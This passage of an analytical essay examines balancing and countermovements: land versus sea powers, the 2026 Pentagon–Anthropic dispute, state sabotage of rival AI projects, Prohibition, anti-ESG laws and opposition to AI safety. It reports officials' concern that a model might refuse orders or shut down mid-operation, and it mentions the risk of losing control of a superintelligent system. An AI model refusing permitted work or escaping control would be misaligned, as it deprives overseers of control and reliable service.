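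In Europe, great powers often formed coalitions against the leading land power. Levy and Thompson had earlier found a strong tendency to do so only once that state had about a third of the great powers' military strength, and in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) they say that great powers did not systematically balance against weaker leaders. By contrast, as naval power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

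Levy and Thompson argue that a large army threatens other states more than a navy does, because an army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government, whereas a navy mostly protects trade. A rival may resent a sea power's control of markets, but it would resent occupation much more. The leading sea power can also offer loans, trade and help against a dangerous neighbor. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism." His answer was that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom, according to a passage from Levy and Thompson reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010).

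Sea powers do have enemies. England and France attacked the Dutch together in 1672, and France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain during the American War of Independence. Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, which fits England's attack on the Dutch. Many people in Asia and Africa would have found Angell's answer absurd, since Britain ruled them. The study concerns great powers, and weaker peoples often could not form a coalition.

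David Blagden challenged Levy and Thompson's findings in a 2011 exchange in *International Security*. He suggested that geography might explain them. Water makes it hard for Britain or the United States to invade a great power in Europe, so other states may feel safe because of the distance rather than because these countries invested in ships. He also objected that states can balance by arming alone. Before 1914, for example, Germany built a large battle fleet to challenge Britain, which a count of alliances would miss.

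In their reply, Levy and Thompson defended both the distinction between land and sea powers and their focus on alliances. Omitting arming matters if the question is whether dominance provokes any resistance, but it does not undermine a claim about coalitions. Portugal and the Netherlands are on the European mainland, so being an island can't be the whole explanation. However, only four states led at sea in 500 years, and they were also rich trading countries. That is too few examples to reliably separate the effects of naval strength, geography and trade. Levy and Thompson had written in 2007 that the pattern probably doesn't generalize to other systems of states.

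### When the powerful actor is a company

A company has no army and is subject to a government that can change the law, so officials rarely need allies to restrain it. Much of the research on balancing is about how equals manage to cooperate, which is of little use here. A company also has protections that states lack. It can challenge the government in court, while Iran had no court that could make Soviet troops leave.

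One exception was the East India Company, which conquered much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers by the middle of the nineteenth century. The British government took over the company's territory in 1858, after a rebellion that began among those soldiers.

Walt's components of threat apply more easily to companies than his predictions about alliances do. An AI lab's power consists of its money, users and technology. The lab is close to a government that has built its models into important systems. A model that can break into computer networks gives the lab something like offensive capability. Officials will also judge whether the lab's leaders are on their side.

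Cases from Russia and China give some evidence of how much a threat to the state's authority matters to authoritarian governments. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the Russian oil company Yukos, funded opposition parties and criticized official corruption. Police arrested him in October 2003, and a state oil company took over most of Yukos. Lukoil, a private oil company of similar size whose head avoided such confrontations, kept its business. In China, Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators in October 2020, and within two weeks they stopped his company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion in shares.

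It is unclear how much defiance explains the Chinese crackdown. Ant was arranging enormous numbers of consumer loans while risking little of its own money, which would worry any financial regulator. Officials soon acted against other large technology companies too, including some whose leaders had said nothing provocative. They may have chosen their targets for their size and reach, with defiance determining which company they acted against first and how harshly they treated each one.

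### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk," and three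 days later an official ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The contractor ban went further than a customer rejecting a supplier's terms and buying elsewhere, because it would have cut Anthropic off from companies that had never objected to its terms.

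The government said it feared that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with military operations. A model might refuse an order or stop working during a mission, and the company that trained it to refuse would be deciding what soldiers could do. Officials also suggested that Anthropic might tamper with its own software. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

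Despite the insults, the disagreement about authority was serious. Hegseth's supporters could reasonably say that Congress, the courts and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a private company should not have a veto. Anthropic could reasonably say that any supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, particularly when the law has not caught up with the technology.

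Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Measure | Result in court |
|---|---|
| Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation as a supply chain risk under one law | Lin temporarily blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
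| Designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases | The appeals court in Washington refused to pause it in April and upheld it, 2 to 1, in September |

Judge Lin first ruled in March that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious," as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports. In her final decision, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she gave weight to the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought were inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur."

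The appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Lin's point about the Pentagon's behavior is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that it did not fear refusal. The military could want a very capable model and still worry about depending on one that might refuse to help. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude are also ambiguous. That seems like a long time if the software was dangerous, but a department that relied on it could not have replaced it immediately.

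Under the two preliminary rulings in the spring, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies could keep buying it, according to MeriTalk. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk even though Lin had ruled for the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

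In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence that they are hostile. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

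Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but investors still wanted its shares. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the company held the largest initial public offering on record that month and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion.

### The export-control order

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a second, more drastic step that the government took while the lawsuits were in progress. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which labs would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Under its terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports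 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1.

Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Their use here therefore suggests that officials feared what the models could do in the wrong hands, whereas the Pentagon had complained that Claude might do too little. The choice of law is only weak evidence of motive, though, because officials tend to use whichever power will work fastest.

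OpenAI also had to change its plans, initially limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The labs could reasonably conclude from the two episodes that they needed the government's permission, whatever the executive order said. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

### Capability, refusal or disloyalty

The Pentagon had treated OpenAI very differently from Anthropic. Within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit language against spying on Americans.

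The Pentagon punished one lab and hired the other in the same week, although both had models that were among the best in the world and could help with the same military tasks. Capability therefore can't explain the different treatment, but it does help explain why the government cared so much. If Claude had been mediocre, Hegseth could have dropped it without an ultimatum, and its restrictions would have affected very little.

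Anthropic's refusal better explains the timing, since the measures against it came within days of its rejecting the term on February 26. The two labs' stated limits sounded similar, but Anthropic insisted on its own prohibitions, while OpenAI agreed to the government's wording and relied more on existing law and technical safeguards. To an official worried about authority, whether a company sets its own limits or accepts the government's could matter more than what the limits are.

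Anthropic's refusal alone would justify ending a contract, but perceived disloyalty better explains why the government tried to stop all civilian agencies and every military contractor from dealing with the company. Anthropic had opposed the administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI, and officials had attacked its links to effective altruism. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Lin's finding of retaliation supports this explanation, but the appeals court's decision counts against it.

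In Walt's terms, the two labs had similar power and offensive capability, and both were moving into classified systems. They differed most in their perceived intentions. The comparison fits his theory well, but it involves only two companies, and officials already distrusted the one that refused. A lab with allies in the White House that refused the same contract term would be a more informative case, but there was none in 2026.

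Capability played a larger role in the June events. OpenAI had cooperated with the Pentagon and had friends in the administration, but the government still asked it to limit a release. Good relations may explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, although a company that has just seen its competitor receive an order may not feel free to refuse. A lab that becomes powerful enough will probably face some government control even if it is on good terms with officials.

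### Sabotage by rival states

Governments that can't regulate an American AI lab might have stronger reasons to fear it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would sabotage any serious bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

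A state has reason to act before a rival succeeds in building superintelligent AI, because the system could threaten the state's survival whether or not the rival controls it. If the United States built such a system and kept control of it, it might be able to disable China's nuclear weapons or outproduce China's military, leaving China unable to defend itself. If the United States lost control, the system might endanger everyone, including China. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

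Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to begin by spying on a state's AI project and then secretly damage it, for example by corrupting its training or its computers. The rival could then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers or power plants. They think neither side will make an all-out attempt at AI dominance, because each knows the other can do this. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend that states tell each other what would provoke an attack and build data centers far from cities.

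Levy and Thompson's findings suggest when states might organize against a country that leads in AI. A leader that mainly sells AI to others resembles a sea power, whose customers gain something from its dominance. If other states come to believe that the leader will use AI to take away their ability to defend themselves, it will look much more like a land power with an invasion force. The same data centers can serve both purposes, and a rival might not find out which one the leader is pursuing until it is too late.

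Critics have doubted that a rival would know when to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that the important advances might be in algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A government could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect, because a country needs to retaliate only after a missile has hit it, and it knows when that has happened.

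Sabotage might also fail. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), argued that stopping a rival's program for long would be hard. A developer can keep copies of a model in many places and move its training to other data centers. An attack that delayed the project by a few months could lead the victim to hide its work better and work faster. Responding to such criticism, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits, and that the alternatives are worse.

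The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the critics. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb program between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it let China test a bomb in 1964 after considering a strike. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel have sabotaged and bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The attackers chose countries that could not do comparable damage in return. The states with the strongest motive to sabotage American or Chinese data centers would be attacking a nuclear power and would have the most to lose.

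### Governments that depend on American labs

Most countries are in no danger of war with the United States, and their governments worry more that Washington could cut off a service they need. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. By the end of October the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that an American agency could make a lab's best models unavailable for nearly three weeks.

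Governments have mostly responded by building alternatives. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centers. France's armed forces arranged to use models from Mistral, a French lab, on computers under French control. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025. India and South Korea are paying for models in their own languages.

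These programs are more like arming than forming an alliance, so a study that counted only coalitions would miss them, as Blagden complained. They are also small. The whole European plan is a fraction of what the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Other governments have moved closer to the American labs. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a large computing center for OpenAI and its partners, which gave the Emirates access to advanced chips that the United States had been restricting. Britain signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI that year to explore using their models in public services. Both governments expected to gain and neither was giving in to a threat, which fits the motive Schweller describes.

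China has come closest to shutting the American labs out. It requires a government review of chatbots offered to its public, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. China also has strong labs of its own, whose cheap open models give other countries a way to depend less on the United States. Europe's new computing centers, by contrast, will rely heavily on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government controls.

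## When a movement's success creates its opponents

Most advocacy movements have few assets, unlike AI labs, which own technology that governments want, fear or depend on. Movements still face organized opponents because people can lose money, status or a way of life when laws or customs change.

A countermovement, in sociology, is a movement that forms to oppose another movement's aims. *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, gives the standard account of when one appears. By their account, the original movement must show signs of success, its goals must threaten the interests of some part of the population, and the opposition must be able to find political allies.

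The threatened interests are often economic. In *Environmental Countermovements*, Brulle and Aronczyk (2019) cite an older observation that countermovements usually represent industries the movement has challenged, and that elites often start them and then recruit people who share their interests or beliefs. But they add that the campaign against climate policy also attracted people who opposed government regulation on principle. The theory has to count values as interests, along with money, or it could not cover conflicts like the one over abortion.

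### Why partial success provokes the most opposition

Meyer and Staggenborg expected a movement to face the most opposition while its outcome is still undecided. A failing movement alarms few people, and a decisive victory can leave opponents with no realistic way to reverse it.

Arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $100 million, and a $5 million campaign would halve the law's chance of passing. If that chance is 4%, the campaign saves the industry $2 million on average, less than it costs. If the chance is 60%, the campaign saves $30 million on average. Once the law has passed, a campaign with a 2% chance of repealing it is again worth only $2 million.

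The fight over women's suffrage in the United States followed this pattern. Opponents formed a national association in 1911, soon after Washington State and California gave women the vote. It disbanded after the Nineteenth Amendment extended the right to the whole country in 1920, and no serious campaign for repeal followed.

The US abortion conflict seems to contradict the theory, because opponents of abortion mobilized after what looked like a decisive victory for its supporters. In 1973 the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in Roe v. Wade. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) describes how the ruling energized opponents, while supporters found it harder to mobilize. Opponents failed to get a constitutional amendment through Congress, then turned to state legislatures, the courts and protests outside clinics. After they got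 Roe overturned in 2022, supporters of legal abortion gained the advantage in mobilizing.

In the American system of government, people who lose a dispute can continue it in many other places, so even a Supreme Court ruling may be only a partial success. Counting such rulings as partial successes preserves the theory but makes it harder to test, since a historian can call any victory partial if opponents later reversed it.

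Activists also have reasons to misrepresent how well they are doing. In 1992 the Supreme Court declined to overturn Roe but allowed states to restrict abortion in new ways. According to Staggenborg, both the abortion-rights and anti-abortion movements eagerly claimed to have lost, probably because a threat brings in supporters. A countermovement may also exaggerate its opponent's success. Researchers who want to know whether a movement's success came before its opposition therefore can't rely on what either side said at the time, and need evidence such as laws and votes.

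Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions are better at explaining why opposition starts than why it lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier income kept growing longer. Gun rights groups depended much less on what was in the news.

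### Prohibition and its repeal

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and became a national organization two years later. It worked through Protestant churches and campaigned on a single issue, alcohol. It told church members which Republican or Democrat would vote against alcohol, rather than running its own candidates. In 1905 it helped defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened one of its bills, and politicians elsewhere took notice.

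Brewers and distillers had the most to lose, and they spent heavily to fight the League. But they didn't cooperate well, because many brewers hoped that a ban would cover only spirits. Taxes on alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue, which gave the government a reason to protect the trade until the income tax of 1913 offered a replacement. When the United States entered the First World War, the brewers' German names and connections became a liability.

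The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, passed Congress in December 1917. The states ratified it in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It was a decisive victory for the League. Repeal would require two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 states could block it. As late as 1930, Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had sponsored the amendment, said repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

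For several years the opposition was as weak as the theory predicts. William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918, but it achieved little until a few very rich men took it over in the late 1920s. They included the brothers Pierre, Irénée and Lammot du Pont, whose family controlled the DuPont chemical company, and John Raskob, a General Motors executive. A few dozen donors then supplied most of its money.

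Their motives are disputed. Supporters of Prohibition said that the du Ponts wanted taxes on drinkers to replace taxes on the rich, and the association itself promised lower income taxes in some of its literature. The historian David Kyvig gave more weight to their objection to federal power over private life. After repeal, several of the association's leaders founded the American Liberty League to fight Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which fits both explanations.

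The association gained an ally in 1928 when Raskob, one of its own members, became chairman of the Democratic National Committee and pushed the party towards repeal. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded a women's organization against it that soon claimed more than a million members. This made it much harder for the Anti-Saloon League to say that it spoke for the nation's mothers.

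The League was also poorly prepared to respond. Its leaders had quarreled over whether to focus on enforcing the law or educating the public. Staggenborg describes a similar problem among opponents of abortion after 2022, when achieving their shared goal exposed disagreements about what to do next. The League's most effective lobbyist, Wayne Wheeler, died in 1927. In 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had been among the League's largest donors, publicly called for repeal.

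By then the Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol much more attractive. Roosevelt ran on a platform of repeal and won. Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933, and the states ratified it on December 5, less than 14 years after Prohibition had taken effect. About 73% of voters in the elections for the state ratifying conventions favored repeal.

Comparing Prohibition with women's suffrage suggests that a legal victory is secure only if it doesn't keep creating opponents. The Eighteenth and Nineteenth Amendments became law within 20 months of each other and were equally hard to repeal. But the Nineteenth, which gave women the vote, created millions of voters with a reason to defend it and took little from most other people. The Eighteenth banned the sale of alcohol, which many people enjoyed, and the government had to keep arresting those who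 disobeyed.

### The campaign against ESG investing

A more recent countermovement opposed investors who consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, such as a company's carbon emissions or treatment of workers, alongside its expected profits. The largest asset managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, became its main targets. They invest the savings of millions of people and normally vote the shares they hold on those people's behalf. By one estimate, these three firms cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies.

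The ESG movement showed clear signs of success. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) reports that annual flows into ESG funds more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, to nearly $650 billion. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a tiny investment firm, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of the big asset managers. The firm wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a future with less oil.

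Oil and gas producers and the states that depended on them feared that capital would become more expensive. Texas collected more than $9 billion in production taxes from the industry in its 2023 fiscal year. The opposition easily found allies there because Republicans controlled the legislature and every statewide office. The movement's success was also partial in Meyer and Staggenborg's sense. It had persuaded many large financial firms but won few binding laws, and it had little influence in the states with the most to lose.

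Critics said that asset managers were using other people's money to impose their own values. A retired oil worker's pension could be invested in a fund whose manager voted against oil companies, and the worker had no say. The complaint was serious even for people who cared about the climate, because they had never chosen BlackRock to represent them. BlackRock replied that climate change was a financial risk and that it was protecting its clients' returns. In 2022 it also began letting some clients decide how to vote their shares.

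Some of the critics had a commercial interest. Vivek Ramaswamy attacked ESG in a 2021 book, *Woke, Inc.*, and the next year started an asset management firm that promised to pursue only profit.

The Texas legislature acted first, with two bills that were introduced in March 2021 and took effect that September. Senate Bill 13 barred the state from investing in companies that "boycott" the energy industry and barred governments in Texas from contracting with them. Senate Bill 19 applied a similar rule to contracts with companies that discriminated against the gun industry. Some lawmakers summed up the first bill as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you." Their model was a 2017 Texas law against companies that boycotted Israel, which the legislature had to rework heavily because it was unconstitutional, according to the Texas Observer. By 2022, 17 states had passed or proposed laws against ESG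 policies.

### What the Texas laws cost

Garrett and Ivanov measured how the two laws affected local governments that borrow for schools, roads and hospitals. These governments sell bonds through underwriters, banks that find investors to buy them. Five large underwriters left the Texas market when the laws took effect: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets. Together they had handled about 35% of the state's municipal borrowing. At least four seem to have left mainly because of the gun law, since they had restricted lending to parts of the gun industry after mass shootings in 2017 and 2018.

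Some places had relied on these banks much more than other places had. The school district in Pflugerville, near Austin, had sold 70% of its bonds through them, while the one in Mesquite, near Dallas, had never used them. Governments that had raised most of their money through the five banks paid up to 0.41 percentage points more in interest, or $41,000 a year on a $10 million bond, as we would expect if the laws raised borrowing costs. Where governments sold bonds by auction, fewer banks bid and the winning bids got worse.

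The study estimated that Texas governments would pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. That is only about $10 to $17 per Texan over the life of the bonds. As Olson's theory would predict, no taxpayers' movement formed to get the money back.

Glenn Hegar, the state comptroller, called this and a similar study "erroneous and fundamentally flawed." According to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024), he argued that the laws' effect can't be isolated because too many other things, including rising interest rates, affect bond prices. Garrett and Ivanov had partly answered this objection. Rising rates affected Pflugerville and Mesquite alike, and the study compared Texas governments with similar ones in other states. But eight months is a short period. Citigroup was already returning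 to the market by April 2022, and other banks could expand over time, so the state may not have kept losing money at the same rate.

The countermovement got much of what it wanted from asset managers. BlackRock supported 47% of shareholders' environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021, and about 4% three years later. In January 2025 it left an international alliance of asset managers committed to cutting emissions, and that June Texas took it off the state's list of energy boycotters. Factors other than the campaign also contributed. Oil shares had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made avoiding them expensive, and BlackRock said that many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive.

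In February 2026 a federal judge, Alan Albright, blocked enforcement of Texas's energy anti-boycott law. Bloomberg Law's *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge* (2026) reports that he found it unconstitutionally vague and said it punished companies for "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels." Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026) warns that the ruling might not be final. The ruling came after BlackRock had already changed its conduct.

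### Did the public turn against gay rights?

Legislators and financiers led the campaign against ESG, and most Americans took no part. In a 2023 Gallup poll, fewer than four in ten said they were at least somewhat familiar with ESG. But people often use "backlash" to mean that the public has turned against a movement for going too far. Political scientists have tested this idea most thoroughly for gay rights.

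In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) define backlash as a large, negative and lasting change in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They randomly assigned each participant an invented news story about one of four topics: an Oregon court legalizing gay marriage, the state legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade, or gun control. Participants then said how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

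*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) reports no backlash to court rulings among 2,402 participants. People who read about a ruling did not become more hostile than people who read about guns. Evangelical Christians and people who favored social hierarchy did not react against the stories either.

An invented story about Oregon may not upset people much, so the researchers surveyed a new group in June 2013, just after the Supreme Court restored gay marriage in California and struck down much of a federal law against it. Opinions were almost the same as before the rulings.

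The participants came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, and workers on such sites tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. However, the researchers found no backlash in large general surveys either. A test held within days of a ruling can't detect anger that develops slowly, for example after months of campaigning against the ruling.

### The defeat of three judges in Iowa

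Researchers could study a longer campaign in Iowa. In April 2009 the state's Supreme Court legalized gay marriage, a decision only about 27% of the public agreed with. In November 2010 voters removed all three justices on the ballot. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote in the 48 years since the system began, and journalists called the result a classic backlash.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Elite Mobilization*. They argued that a spontaneous public revolt should attract many small donations from Iowans, while a campaign organized by national leaders should attract a few large ones from elsewhere. They compared the money spent against the justices with donations to the challengers in the same year's races for governor and senator.

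| Iowa campaign, 2010 | Number of donors | Average donation | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three justices | 6 | About $165,000 | 1% |
| Terry Branstad, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 75.5% |
| Roxanne Conlin, for the US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 59.6% |

The campaign began in August 2010, 16 months after the ruling, when Bob Vander Plaats took up the cause. He had just lost the Republican primary for governor. Organizers recruited more than 100 pastors to preach against the justices and reminded sympathetic voters to turn over the ballot, since the judges were on the back. Among people who voted for governor, the share who skipped the vote on Justice Michael Streit fell from about 39% in 2002 to 13% in 2010. The drop was largest in counties with many evangelicals.

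Meanwhile, Iowans' support for gay marriage rose from 26.8% before the ruling to 28.7% shortly afterwards, and reached about 36% by March 2011.

This is good evidence that the ruling did not turn Iowans against gay marriage, but weaker evidence that elites caused the judges' defeat. Six donors can pay for advertisements, but more than 500,000 people voted to remove each justice. Most Iowans had disagreed with the ruling from the beginning, so the campaign only had to tell them that they could punish the judges and how.

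Large donations are also normal in these elections. Comparable campaigns in other states had few donors and an average donation of more than $42,000, and the Iowa justices did not campaign for themselves. The out-of-state money was more unusual. In 2012 opponents tried to remove a fourth justice, David Wiggins, over the same ruling. They raised more money per judge than in 2010, and 68% of it came from within Iowa, but Wiggins kept his seat with 54.5% of the vote. Money and organization were evidently not enough, even with more local funding.

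### How far the finding extends

Even on gay rights, some studies found that public opinion moved against the winners. In June 2003 the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal fell from 60% in May to 48% in late July, and it took about four years to recover. Bishin and colleagues acknowledge studies of this ruling but consider such changes mostly fleeting. A four-year drop makes little difference to the history of gay rights, but it could easily decide an election or a vote on a state constitution.

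The definition of mass backlash also affects the result. Bishin and colleagues count a reaction only if the public started it. But nearly every political campaign needs leaders and donors, so finding them in one doesn't show that the public was indifferent.

The researchers asked whether opinion might turn against other groups, and there is reason to expect different results on other issues. Allowing a gay couple to marry takes nothing tangible from their neighbors. People are more likely to change their minds about a policy that burdens them or removes something they rely on. Public support for legal abortion grew after the Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022, as Staggenborg reports, and that August voters in conservative Kansas rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution by 59% to 41%. Opposition to local data centers also grew before most politicians had taken up the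 issue.

Repeal probably combined both processes. No reliable opinion polls existed at the time, but a country that had elected legislatures willing to ban alcohol later voted overwhelmingly to bring it back. Rich men paid for much of the campaign, and many voters already wanted repeal.

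## The campaign against the AI safety movement

In 2023 the AI safety movement began to have the kind of success that can provoke a countermovement. In May hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Over the next three years the movement gained opponents in universities, investment firms, AI labs and the White House, who often had little in common.

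### Funder-paid staff in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

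Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow in their office. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to get a license, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1917 law bans outside salaries for federal employees, but a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought such fellows should at least avoid working on issues where their funder wants a particular policy.

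Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $15.5 million in two months of 2023 to the RAND Corporation. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the RAND grants and had just joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. A RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked another group of recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet," which RAND explained by saying the plan was unfinished.

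The harshest critics in the article worked on harms that AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to make one serious attempt at AI legislation and then lose interest. If he was right, the more time senators spent on a future catastrophe, the less they would have to help people whom algorithms were already harming. Both also thought that licenses would protect the largest labs from competition.

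Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or tell fellows which office to join. He and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for fellows in the same way. Supporters and critics agreed that Horizon had influence partly because very few congressional staff members understood the technology.

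### Investors and open models

Investors had begun to attack the movement a few months earlier. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, compared AI safety to an alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle had called "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competitors. Andreessen argued that sincere people who feared AI were giving cover to companies that wanted the government to protect them from startups. In a manifesto that October, he listed "existential risk," "tech ethics" and ESG among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

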